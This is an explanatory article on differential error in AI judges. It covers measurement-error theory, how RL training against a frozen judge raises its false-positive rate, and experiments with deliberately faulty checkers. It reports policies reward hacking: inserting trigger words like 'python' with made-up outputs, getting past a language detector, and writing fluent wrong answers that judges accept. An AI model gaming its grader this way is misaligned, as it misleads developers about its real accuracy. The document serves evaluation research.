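# Do an AI judge's errors depend on the outputs a policy learns to produce?

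## What it means for a judge's errors to be differential

An AI judge is a language model that reads another model's response and accepts it, rejects it or scores it. Developers use judges where responses can't easily be checked mechanically and human graders would be too slow or too expensive. They average the verdicts over a set of test prompts to report a model's accuracy, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe such figures as direct inputs to capability assessments and release decisions. Developers also use the same verdicts as the reward in training.

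Developers measure how often an AI judge errs by running it on responses whose correctness is already known. Those responses usually come from the model before training. Training changes how the model writes, so the measured error rate may not hold for its new responses. Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s, in which a diagnostic test errs more often in one group of people than in another. They call a test's errors *differential* when this happens and *nondifferential* when it does not.

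### Training against a judge

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the judge scores each response, and an update to the policy's weights makes the high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to update the policy, compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem and the judge accepts five of them. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the group's average reward is 0.625. Each accepted answer's reward is 0.375 above the average, and each rejected answer's is 0.625 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation and pushes the probability of each answer up or down accordingly. If one of the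 five accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same upward push as the four correct ones.

Many training runs also include a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty discourages this movement, but it does not depend on whether a response is correct.

A judge is frozen if its weights and instructions stay the same throughout. Any change in a frozen judge's error rates must come from a change in the responses it reads.

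### The four counts behind an error rate

A judge makes an error when its verdict disagrees with a response's true label. That label is either correct or wrong, and it comes from an answer key, a set of tests or an expert review that the judge does not see. Counting the responses with each combination of true label and verdict gives a table of four counts. The table below does this for 1,000 invented responses from a policy before training.

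| | Correct response | Wrong response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Judge rejects | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, here 450 out of 500, or 0.9. Medical writers call it sensitivity. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, here 100 out of 500, or 0.2. Specificity is 1 − FPR. Youden's index is J = TPR − FPR, here 0.7. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often has a J of 0, however strict or lenient it is.

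Simple agreement with the true label is easier to explain, but it changes with the mix of correct and incorrect responses, even when the judge's TPR and FPR stay fixed. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, this judge agrees with the true label 85% of the time. At the same rates, agreement rises to 89% for a policy that is right nine times in ten and falls to 81% for one that is right one time in ten. TPR and FPR don't depend on the mix because each is calculated within one class. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing among judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

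This independence means only that a change in the proportion of correct responses does not by itself change the two rates. The rates can still change if the kind of wrong response changes. Collot and colleagues want the labeled set to include responses from several models so that it captures biases specific to each.

### The definition

Write H for the true label, V for the verdict and G for the policy that wrote the response. The judge's error is nondifferential with respect to the policy if

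P(V = accept | H = h, G = g) is the same for every policy g,

both when h is "correct" and when h is "wrong". In the language of probability, V is independent of G conditional on H. Once somebody knows that a response is wrong, learning which policy wrote it says nothing further about the chance that the judge accepts it. For a yes-or-no verdict, this comes down to equal TPRs and equal FPRs across the policies. If either pair differs, the error is differential.

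van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to common misconceptions about measurement error, define nondifferential error in an outcome in the same way. They add that some authors use a broader version, in which the error probability must also stay constant across other variables. For judges that extension is useful, since G need not be a policy. It can be the length of the response, or a confident closing sentence. A judge's errors might be differential on length and nondifferential on everything else, so the word "differential" means little until one says on what.

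The epidemiologist's terms carry over like this:

| Epidemiology | Judged evaluation |
|---|---|
| Exposure (a drug, a job, a habit) | Which policy wrote the response |
| Outcome (disease or recovery) | Whether the response is correct |
| Mismeasured outcome (test result) | The judge's verdict |
| The null (exposure has no effect) | The policies are equally accurate |

Much of the epidemiological literature concerns errors in measuring the exposure, because people misremember what they ate or which chemicals they handled. Here the exposure is known exactly, and only the outcome is measured with error. The closest medical analogy is therefore a clinical trial with an imperfect measure of recovery, which Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) discuss in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*. The investigators assign the treatment, so they know who received it, but they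 use a questionnaire score to classify patients as responders. Misclassification is nondifferential if the questionnaire has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in both arms, and differential if either one differs between arms.

A test's accuracy can depend on the exposure being studied. *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives the example of firefighters. They tend to undergo more medical screening than the general population, so more of their prostate cancers are found, and studies may report a raised risk for that reason alone. Women who work night shifts may attend breast screening less often, which would lead studies to understate their risk of breast cancer.

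### One judge, two policies

Return to the judge with TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.2. If a share p of a policy's responses is correct, the judge accepts a share

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Before training, p is 0.50 and the judge accepts 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 of the responses. Suppose training raises accuracy to 0.60 and leaves both error rates unchanged. The judge then accepts 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 of the responses, so its acceptance rate rises by seven points while accuracy rises by ten. Collot and colleagues show that a judge with constant error rates multiplies any true difference between two models by J = TPR − FPR, which is 0.7 here. The measured gain is too small but has the right sign, so someone who uses it only to choose the better policy will choose correctly given enough data.

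Suppose instead that accuracy falls to 0.45 and the FPR rises to 0.5, while the TPR stays at 0.9. The acceptance rate is then 0.405 + 0.275 = 0.68.

| | True accuracy | TPR | FPR | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| After training, error rates unchanged | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| After training, FPR higher | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The policy that got worse has the best score in the table. The acceptance rates don't show that it got worse, because a successful training run would also produce a rise like the one from 0.55 to 0.68.

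Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a study of judges that compare successive versions of AI agents, splits the judged change into its parts. Slightly rearranged, the identity reads:

judged change = J(old) × true change + ΔTPR × p(new) + ΔFPR × (1 − p(new)),

where Δ means new minus old. In the example the first term is 0.7 × (−0.05) = −0.035. The TPR term is zero, and the FPR term is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165. They add up to the 13-point rise. The identity also shows how little it takes. To hide the five-point loss completely, the FPR would have had to rise only from 0.20 to about 0.264.

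Reversals of this kind happen with real judges. Li used 155 tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer-service work and bases the reward on the final state of a database. Two agents differed by nine points on that reward, but one judge ranked them in the opposite order because it penalized a procedural habit that didn't affect the reward. Li also compared 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents using three judges, with software tests as the reference. Of the 60 combinations of pair and judge, 32 had a detectable differential component. None of these agents had trained against the judges, so the results don't directly measure the effect of such training, but they show that a frozen judge's errors can differ between policies even without it.

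### Matching summary statistics are not enough

Checking that the judge is about as accurate on the new policy as on the old one is reasonable, but it can miss differential errors entirely. In the original table, the judge makes 50 false rejections and 100 false acceptances. Suppose the trained policy is also right exactly half the time, but the judge now accepts every correct response and 150 of the 500 wrong ones. Agreement with the true label is 85% in both cases, and J is 0.7 in both, since 0.9 − 0.2 equals 1.0 − 0.3. But the acceptance rate rises from 0.55 to 0.65, although the policy has not improved.

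The balance between the two kinds of mistake changed. False acceptances raise the reported accuracy and false rejections lower it, so the judge's signed error is the rate of false acceptances minus the rate of false rejections, which was 5 points before and 15 points after. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws the same lesson from the classical literature, that a comparison between groups is off by the difference in their signed errors, regardless of the pooled accuracy.

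A poor judge can also give a good comparison. In one case from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), two models answered law questions, and their true accuracies differed by 2.6 points. Mistral Large, as judge, had a very low J for both models, but its biases on the two were nearly equal and mostly cancelled. A judge from the Gemma family was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its point estimate of the difference had the wrong sign. The worse judge gave the better comparison by coincidence, as the paper says, and nobody could have predicted this beforehand.

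### The same task or the same average

So far TPR and FPR have been averages over all the tasks in a test set. Li distinguishes this *marginal* sense from a task-by-task, or *conditional*, one. A judge is conditionally nondifferential if, on every task, it is equally likely to accept a correct response whoever wrote it, and equally likely to accept a wrong response whoever wrote it. It is marginally nondifferential if its average TPR and FPR are the same whoever wrote the responses. Neither property implies the other.

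A judge's overall FPR can change during training even if the judge treats the old and new policies' responses the same way on every task. In an invented example, half of 1,000 tasks are easy and half are hard, and the judge accepts 10% of wrong responses to easy tasks and 30% of wrong responses to hard ones, whichever policy wrote them. Before training, the policy fails 250 of each, so the judge's overall FPR is 0.20. Training fixes 200 of the easy failures and none of the hard ones. Of the remaining 300 wrong responses, 250 are on hard tasks, so the overall FPR rises to 0.27.

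The size of the error in a reported accuracy depends on the judge's average error rates, regardless of whether they changed because of the task mix or because the judge favors something in the new policy's writing. The cause matters a great deal for diagnosis, however. If the FPR rises from 0.20 to 0.27, a developer might suspect that the policy has learned to fool the judge, even if it has only learned to solve the easy problems.

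The mix of tasks can reverse a comparison by itself. Li shows that under a conditionally nondifferential judge, only tasks on which the two versions differ contribute to the expected gap, each in proportion to the judge's J on that task. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, a new version passes 100 that the old one failed and fails 60 that the old one passed. The new version is four points better. But if J is 0.3 on the 100 tasks and 0.8 on the 60, the expected gap under the judge is a gain of 30 tasks minus a loss of 48, which makes the new version look 1.8 points worse.

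### When error does not bias towards the null

Researchers who admit to measurement error often reassure readers that, if the error is nondifferential, it can only have weakened the association they found. This is called bias towards the null. It occurred in the two-policy example, where a ten-point difference shrank to seven. Someone who sees a large gain in a judge's scores might similarly argue that the true gain must be even larger.

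The rule has many exceptions. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, list conditions the rule needs beyond nondifferential error. The errors must be independent of errors in the other variables, an exposure with more than two categories needs further conditions, and the error must not interact with other sources of bias such as selection. The rule also assumes that the error is *exactly* nondifferential. A comparison of two policies by accept-or-reject verdicts meets some of these conditions by construction, since we know which policy produced each output, but no feature of the design ensures that the error is exactly nondifferential.

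Even then, the rule describes an average over many repetitions of a study. Jurek and colleagues simulated a cohort of 10,000 people in which exposure multiplied the risk of disease by 1.5 and was classified with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. With half the people exposed and a baseline risk of 1%, the average estimate was 1.28, which is closer to 1 than the true ratio. But 19% of the simulated studies overestimated the true ratio, and 9% produced an estimate below 1. The judge example is similar. With 200 independent responses from each policy, a true gain of ten points and an expected judged gain of seven, a normal approximation gives about a 27% chance that the judged gain exceeds ten points and about an 8% chance that it is negative.

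The effect of nondifferential error also depends on how the outcome is measured and whether results are compared as differences or ratios. The factor J comes from reducing an outcome to yes or no; for a continuous outcome, as van Smeden and colleagues note, nondifferential error may leave the estimated effect unbiased. Cappelleri and Chambers reanalyzed a trial of sildenafil in which 48% of the treated men and 14% of the placebo group counted as responders. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88 in both arms, they estimated that the true difference in response rates was 0.41, only modestly larger than the observed 0.34. But the ratio of the two rates rose from 3.5 to almost 19, because most of the apparent responders on placebo were probably false positives. A developer's report that a policy "doubled its pass rate" can be distorted in the same way.

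### Nearly nondifferential is not safe

Almost equal error rates do not guarantee bias towards the null, even when all the other conditions of the rule are met. Jurek and colleagues show this in *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008), with examples in which the misclassification departs only slightly from nondifferential.

Differential errors matter most when two policies are close in accuracy, as successive checkpoints from one training run tend to be. If accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and the judge's FPR drifts from 0.20 to 0.25, with TPR fixed at 0.9, the acceptance rate rises from 0.55 to 0.588, so a two-point gain appears as almost four. An FPR of about 0.213 would be enough to cancel the shrinkage that constant error rates cause, and anything higher exaggerates the gain. To measure a drift from 0.20 to 0.213, with the estimate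 two standard errors from zero, a developer would need roughly 8,000 wrong responses with true labels from each policy, far more than most audits include.

The 2008 paper advises against assuming exact nondifferentiality unless it follows logically from the facts of the situation. A judge's errors can depend on which policy wrote a response, even if the judge doesn't know which one did, when the two policies write differently and the judge's mistakes depend on the writing. Blinding, the reason people tend to give first, is therefore not enough to justify the assumption. Van Smeden and colleagues list the medical version of the blinding argument among their myths. In their example, researchers may record family history of disease years before anybody falls ill, but people with a strong family history tend to recall it more accurately and are also at higher risk. The error is then related to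 the outcome even though the outcome had not yet happened when the history was recorded.

### What a cut-off does to a score

Many judges return a number, such as a grade from 1 to 10, and the developer accepts everything above a threshold. Applying the threshold can create differential error where there was none, as Flegal and colleagues showed for epidemiology in 1991. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that people close to a category boundary are the most likely to land on the wrong side of it. If their risk of disease also differs from that of people far from the boundary, the misclassification is related to the disease.

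The epidemiological result concerns a continuous exposure, such as grams of red meat per day, but the same logic works for an outcome. Suppose a response is good if its underlying quality is above zero, and the judge's score equals that quality plus random noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 for every policy. A bad response scores above zero 31% of the time if its quality is half a unit below zero, and 2% of the time if it is two units below. If a policy's bad responses are split equally between these two levels, the judge's FPR is about 17%. If training improves most of the worse ones, so that 90% of bad responses are only half a unit below zero, the FPR rises to 28%, even though the scores are as accurate as before and no response has exploited the judge.

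The developer's choice of threshold can also affect whether a judge's errors are differential. In *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, splitting a mismeasured exposure into two categories produced noticeable differential error when the cut-off was at the extremes of the observed values. For a judge, the equivalent would be a pass mark that few responses reach, though how much harm it does must depend on where each policy's responses fall.

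The near-miss account applies most naturally to work of graded quality, like essays or summaries. It applies less obviously to a sum with one right answer, where a close answer is still wrong, unless the judge's score also depends on how plausible the working looks. Coding patches lie somewhere in between. Consistent with the account, Li found that the judges falsely accepted failed patches from more capable agents more often than failed patches from weaker ones on the same tasks. The association appeared again in a second set of eight agent configurations tested on the same 250 coding issues, where the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. The data are observational, so they cannot show whether strong agents' failures are closer to correct or only look it.

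## How training can raise the error rate of a judge that never changes

A judge usually accepts some kinds of wrong answer more often than others. It might catch an arithmetic slip in a badly laid-out solution but miss the same slip in a well-written one. Its false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of wrong answer a policy writes, so it can change when the policy does, even if the judge's error rate on each kind stays the same.

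Write w(k) for the share of a policy's wrong answers that are of kind k, and a(k) for the probability that the judge accepts an answer of that kind. Then

FPR = the sum over all kinds k of w(k) × a(k).

Freezing the judge fixes a(k), its probability of accepting each kind of error, but the policy still determines w(k), the share of wrong answers that are of each kind. Suppose a policy makes either obvious or fluent errors on a maths problem, and the judge accepts obvious errors with probability 0.1 and fluent ones with probability 0.8. Before training, 90% of the wrong answers are obvious errors, so the FPR is 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. If training reversed the proportions, the same judge would have an FPR of 0.01 + 0.72 = 0.73.

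### How far training shifts the mix

Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, so it should shift the mix towards fluent errors. How far it goes has an exact answer in an idealized case, where training finds the policy that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting policy.

A larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure to please the judge. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the expected reward of a response y is its acceptance probability a(y). The best policy then gives y the probability

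π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β a(y)) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any candidate policy μ, the objective equals (log Z − KL(μ‖π)) / β. Since Z doesn't depend on μ, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions match and positive otherwise, the maximum is at μ = π.

Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use for optimal policies to control theory work from the 2000s. It simplifies real training, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that practical algorithms approximate it when they run close to convergence on a flexible enough model.

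With β = 5, the formula multiplies the weight of each obvious error by exp(0.5), about 1.65, and each fluent error by exp(4), about 54.6. The mix of obvious and fluent errors shifts from 90/10 to roughly 21/79, and the FPR rises from 0.17 to 0.65.

Whether the policy also gets worse depends on how often the judge accepts correct answers. The table below compares a judge that accepts each correct answer with probability 0.9 to one that accepts each with probability 0.7, assuming that half the answers are correct before training.

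| β | Fluent share of wrong answers | FPR | Accuracy, TPR 0.9 | Accuracy, TPR 0.7 | Share accepted, TPR 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

When the TPR is 0.9, accuracy keeps rising. The judge is much worse at catching the errors that remain, but there are few of them. When the TPR is 0.7, the judge is more likely to accept a fluent error than a correct answer. Accuracy improves until the FPR passes 0.7, at a β of about 5.7, and then declines. The share of accepted answers keeps rising, so the turning point isn't visible in the judge's scores.

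### How fast the rate rises

The general result for one prompt needs only a little calculus. Among wrong answers alone, the formula still multiplies each answer's weight by exp(β a(y)), so its share w(y) changes with β at the rate

dw(y)/dβ = w(y) × (a(y) − FPR).

A wrong answer gains share if the judge accepts it more often than the average wrong answer, and loses share otherwise. Multiplying by a(y) and adding up over all wrong answers gives

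dFPR/dβ = the sum of w(y) × a(y) × (a(y) − FPR) = the variance of a(y) among wrong answers.

*BRAT* (2026) states the corresponding identity for all responses together: the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance.

A variance can't be negative, so on a single prompt the FPR never falls as β grows. It stays constant only if the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer the policy might write. This condition is nondifferential error within the class of wrong answers, and any departure from it lets training raise the FPR. In the example, the variance is 0.044 at the start and peaks at 0.12 when β is about 3.1 and the two kinds of error are equally common. The FPR therefore climbs slowly at first and then faster, so a developer who checks it only early in training may underestimate how much it will rise.

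The same argument applies to correct answers, so the TPR also rises if the judge accepts some correct answers more readily than others. The judge's J can therefore rise or fall. The accuracy p on the prompt changes at the rate p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR), which is positive when J is positive. This is a special case of a result by Shapira and colleagues, who show that the change in any feature of the responses is proportional to its covariance, under the starting policy, with exp(β × reward). They also show that this change can reverse direction as β grows, because rare responses with very high rewards come to dominate the covariance.

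*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same condition on J for GRPO, without assuming that training reaches an optimum. In its model, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. Apart from its effect on the sign of J, noise in the reward changes only the speed of learning. This result assumes that the two error rates stay constant. The paper notes that they may drift in practice, in which case J gives only the direction of learning at each moment, and a judge's J could start well above zero but no longer be positive later in training.

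### Many prompts at once

Developers usually report one FPR for a whole set of prompts. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, this pooled figure rose because training fixed only easy failures. It can also fall, even though the FPR on each prompt cannot. If the KL penalty applies to each prompt separately and training doesn't alter how often each prompt comes up, the pooled FPR changes with β at the rate

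the average variance within prompts − the covariance across prompts between FPR and p × J,

where both the average and the covariance weight each prompt by its wrong answers. The product p × J is the proportional rate at which a prompt loses its wrong answers.

Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, half the policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts correct answers with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.3. On the second, the policy is always wrong, and the judge accepts its answers with probability 0.1. The pooled FPR is 0.17. At β = 5, almost all answers to the first prompt are correct, and the pooled FPR falls to 0.11, although the judge's error rates on each prompt have not changed.

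A judge's error rate can differ greatly between prompts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, cites a verifier that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A steady pooled false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned nothing about the judge, because the rate can rise on individual prompts while the incorrect responses shift toward prompts where it is lower, and the two changes can cancel.

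### Errors that only look random

So far the judge's verdict has involved chance, as it does when a language model samples its output. But many judges always give the same verdict on the same response. For such a judge, a(y) is always 0 or 1, and the text alone determines its errors, so they aren't random in the strict sense. An FPR of 0.17 means that it accepts the same 17% of the wrong answers every time.

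The variance of a(y) among wrong answers is FPR × (1 − FPR). Taken literally, the formula then predicts that the odds of the judge accepting a wrong answer are multiplied by exp(β). At β = 5, this would raise an FPR of 0.17 to 0.97, regardless of what the judge's mistakes have in common.

Real policies don't behave like this, because they can't set the probability of every answer separately. An update to a neural network's weights changes many responses at once, usually ones that share some feature. If the policy can control only whether its errors are fluent, and the judge accepts 80% of the fluent ones and 10% of the others, it can at best reweight the two kinds by their average acceptance rates. The FPR then rises to 0.65, as before. If the accepted errors have nothing in common that the policy can control, the FPR stays at 0.17, and the judge's mistakes affect training as random ones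 would.

The effect of the judge's errors therefore depends on whether the policy can find and learn their pattern. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. Some consistent errors aren't exploitable. In one study they cite, faulty unit tests kept accepting wrong programs, but the share of such programs didn't grow over 800 training steps.

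A trigger that the policy never produces is also harmless, because the formula multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. A rare trigger can do harm, though. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a judge that overrates a small set of bad outputs. The judge looks almost perfectly calibrated on samples from the starting model, but with enough pressure the trained model produces almost nothing but those bad outputs. Suppose that one wrong answer in 1,000 has a feature that makes the judge accept it every time, and that the judge accepts the other wrong answers with probability 0.1. The FPR is 0.101 before training and 0.90 at β = 10.

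An audit of 500 wrong answers has about a 61% chance of containing no example of the feature. A training run that samples 128 wrong answers per step for 500 steps would include the feature about 64 times, even if it never became more common. This is why Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend against choosing answers for expert review only from the starting model's typical output.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

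Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of these ideas in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer, and deliberately added errors to that program. They also kept the correct version, so they could track the models' true accuracy and both of the faulty program's error rates throughout training.

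In their terminology, random noise depends only on whether the answer is right, so it is nondifferential. They produced it by flipping a fixed percentage of verdicts. A systematic error also depends on the question or the text of the answer, and they added several systematic errors, one at a time. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers numerically close to the true one. Another accepted any answer containing a chosen word, and others rejected correct answers written in a certain format or in English.

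The main experiments used two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, trained for up to 500 steps with four answers per question. The table gives the percentage of single attempts at 500 new questions that were correct.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
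| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random noise mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning rather than preventing it, because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its true positive rate began close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. For both models, the true positive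 rate rose quickly and accuracy then improved.

Systematic false positives did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from. Accuracy plateaued well above its starting point.

With "python" as the trigger, accuracy collapsed. The policy replaced its usual working with a Python program and a made-up output, which it gave as its answer. For the sum above, one such answer was about −33.05, while the correct answer is 79.637. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the policy put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy plateaued.

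The results held across three random seeds and two other GRPO variants, and the same three patterns appeared with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the task was narrow, and the checker was a program with known faults. An AI judge is likely to have many unknown faults, and Gupta and Joshi report several cases in which policies found them.

### Which triggers do the damage

The FPR before training poorly predicted how well the trained policies would perform. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value and restricted it to one side. It then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the trained policies were worse, especially OLMo. A plausible reason is that the one-sided rule consistently pushed the policy to err in one direction.

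To explain why "python" and "Certainly" had such different effects, the paper introduces *conditional advantage*, which is the average standardized reward that GRPO would give answers containing the trigger if it used the correct checker. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others and negative if they tend to be worse.

The researchers then looked for three-token phrases that appeared in between 5% and 15% of OLMo's answers before training. They used 51 of these as triggers, 29 with positive conditional advantage and 22 with negative, and trained a separate policy for each. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

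| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Frequent phrases with negative conditional advantage led to collapse. One of them, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases with negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did harm, because the policy was learning to solve the sums and correct answers seldom contained them. Phrases with positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working, even if they were rare at first, and produced a plateau.

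Gupta and Joshi summarize this by saying that the fall in accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors and never multiply them. The product is at best a rough guide. It is −0.008 for "let me verify", where the run was almost unharmed, and only about twice as large, −0.017, for "reason step by", where accuracy ended near zero. The product is positive for the two phrases with positive conditional advantage, yet both of those runs lost accuracy.

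How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" caused a false acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not end in collapse. The Qwen run started to collapse, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the trigger at all. The difference in reward between correct and wrong answers explains this better than a low conditional advantage, which is Gupta and Joshi's explanation. Conditional advantage depends on true correctness and on whether the phrase is present, so making the trigger less reliable does not lower it. A trigger that always works makes a wrong answer worth as much as a correct one. At 80%, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer with the trigger gets 0.8 on average, so a policy that writes "python" every time still gets more reward when its sum is right.

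Length was a harder pattern to exploit. When the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell in a certain range, the FPR mostly stayed below 0.3. It went higher for wide ranges and for lengths near 300 tokens, which is about how long answers became under the correct checker anyway. The starting policy also mattered. In a separate experiment, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that had ruined the base models had no effect on it.

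Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct checker on some of the steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policies kept writing the trigger, and the FPR still rose to 1. They had learned to both write the trigger and solve the sum, so the faulty checker's FPR was at its highest even though the policies were performing well.

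### Lucky scores are a different problem

A judge's score can also be too high because a developer picked the highest of many noisy scores, which can happen without any learning or differential error. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 200 responses each, and the judge would accept 62% of each checkpoint's responses in the long run. The best of the ten will score about 67% on average by chance. If the developer tests that checkpoint again on fresh responses, its expected score is 62%. But if a policy has learned to write fluent errors, its score will still be too high on fresh responses, however many the developer collects.

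Picking the best of several responses can involve both effects. If the untrained policy writes eight wrong answers to a question, the earlier example's judge, which accepts obvious errors with probability 0.1 and fluent ones with probability 0.8, has a 77% chance of accepting at least one. If the developer selects an accepted answer and asks for a second, independent verdict, the judge will accept it again with probability 0.43. With purely random errors, that figure would be 0.17. The rise from 0.17 to 0.43 occurs because selected answers are fluent more often, and the rest of the first verdict's inflation is luck. Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the best of N responses makes a feature more common whenever that feature is overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, so selection can raise a judge's FPR without changing the policy's weights.

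A deterministic judge gives the same verdict every time it grades the same response, so the developer has to draw new responses instead of asking for a second verdict. In this example, the judge would accept 17% of new wrong answers from the untrained policy and 65% of those from the policy trained at β = 5.

Each training update also rewards some answers that the judge scored too high. If those errors are random, they fall on different answers in the next batch, and their effects on the policy tend to cancel out over many steps. But when the judge consistently favors a feature, training pushes the policy toward that feature every time it appears.

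## What training experiments have found

On a single prompt, training should raise a frozen judge's FPR unless the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer the policy might write. That result doesn't establish how large the rise is for a real judge, or whether it appears across a whole test set. Measuring the rise requires the judge's verdicts on outputs from before and after training, plus true labels for both. Such measurements are scarce. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the error rates in the studies they surveyed came from a fixed set of outputs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tracked the FPR through training. Both used grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K, so a program could check the final answers.

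### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou used self-play, in which one model both writes the answers and judges them. In each round, a model from the Qwen3 family wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them without seeing the answer key. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Most runs had two rounds. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy on 1,319 separate test questions.

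In the main experiments, Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning and asked for only a short trace and an answer. This kept accuracy low, which provided many wrong answers to study but made the setting artificial.

During self-play with the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three seeds, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge's acceptance rate already exceeded accuracy by 51 percentage points before training, and self-play widened the gap to 74 points.

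Almost all of the change came from false positives. In the seed for which Zhou lists both error rates, the false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while the true positive rate stayed at about 0.96, so J, the difference between them, fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Because about 80% of the answers were wrong, this rise in false positives adds roughly 20 points to the pass rate.

Self-play updates the same model that does the judging, so the judge might simply have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had a frozen copy of each original model score the wrong answers to 128 test questions:

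| Model | FPR before self-play | FPR after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the difference lies in the kind of wrong answers produced. The 8B model was the strictest of the three judges on its own base outputs but the most lenient after training.

### Eight judges that never change

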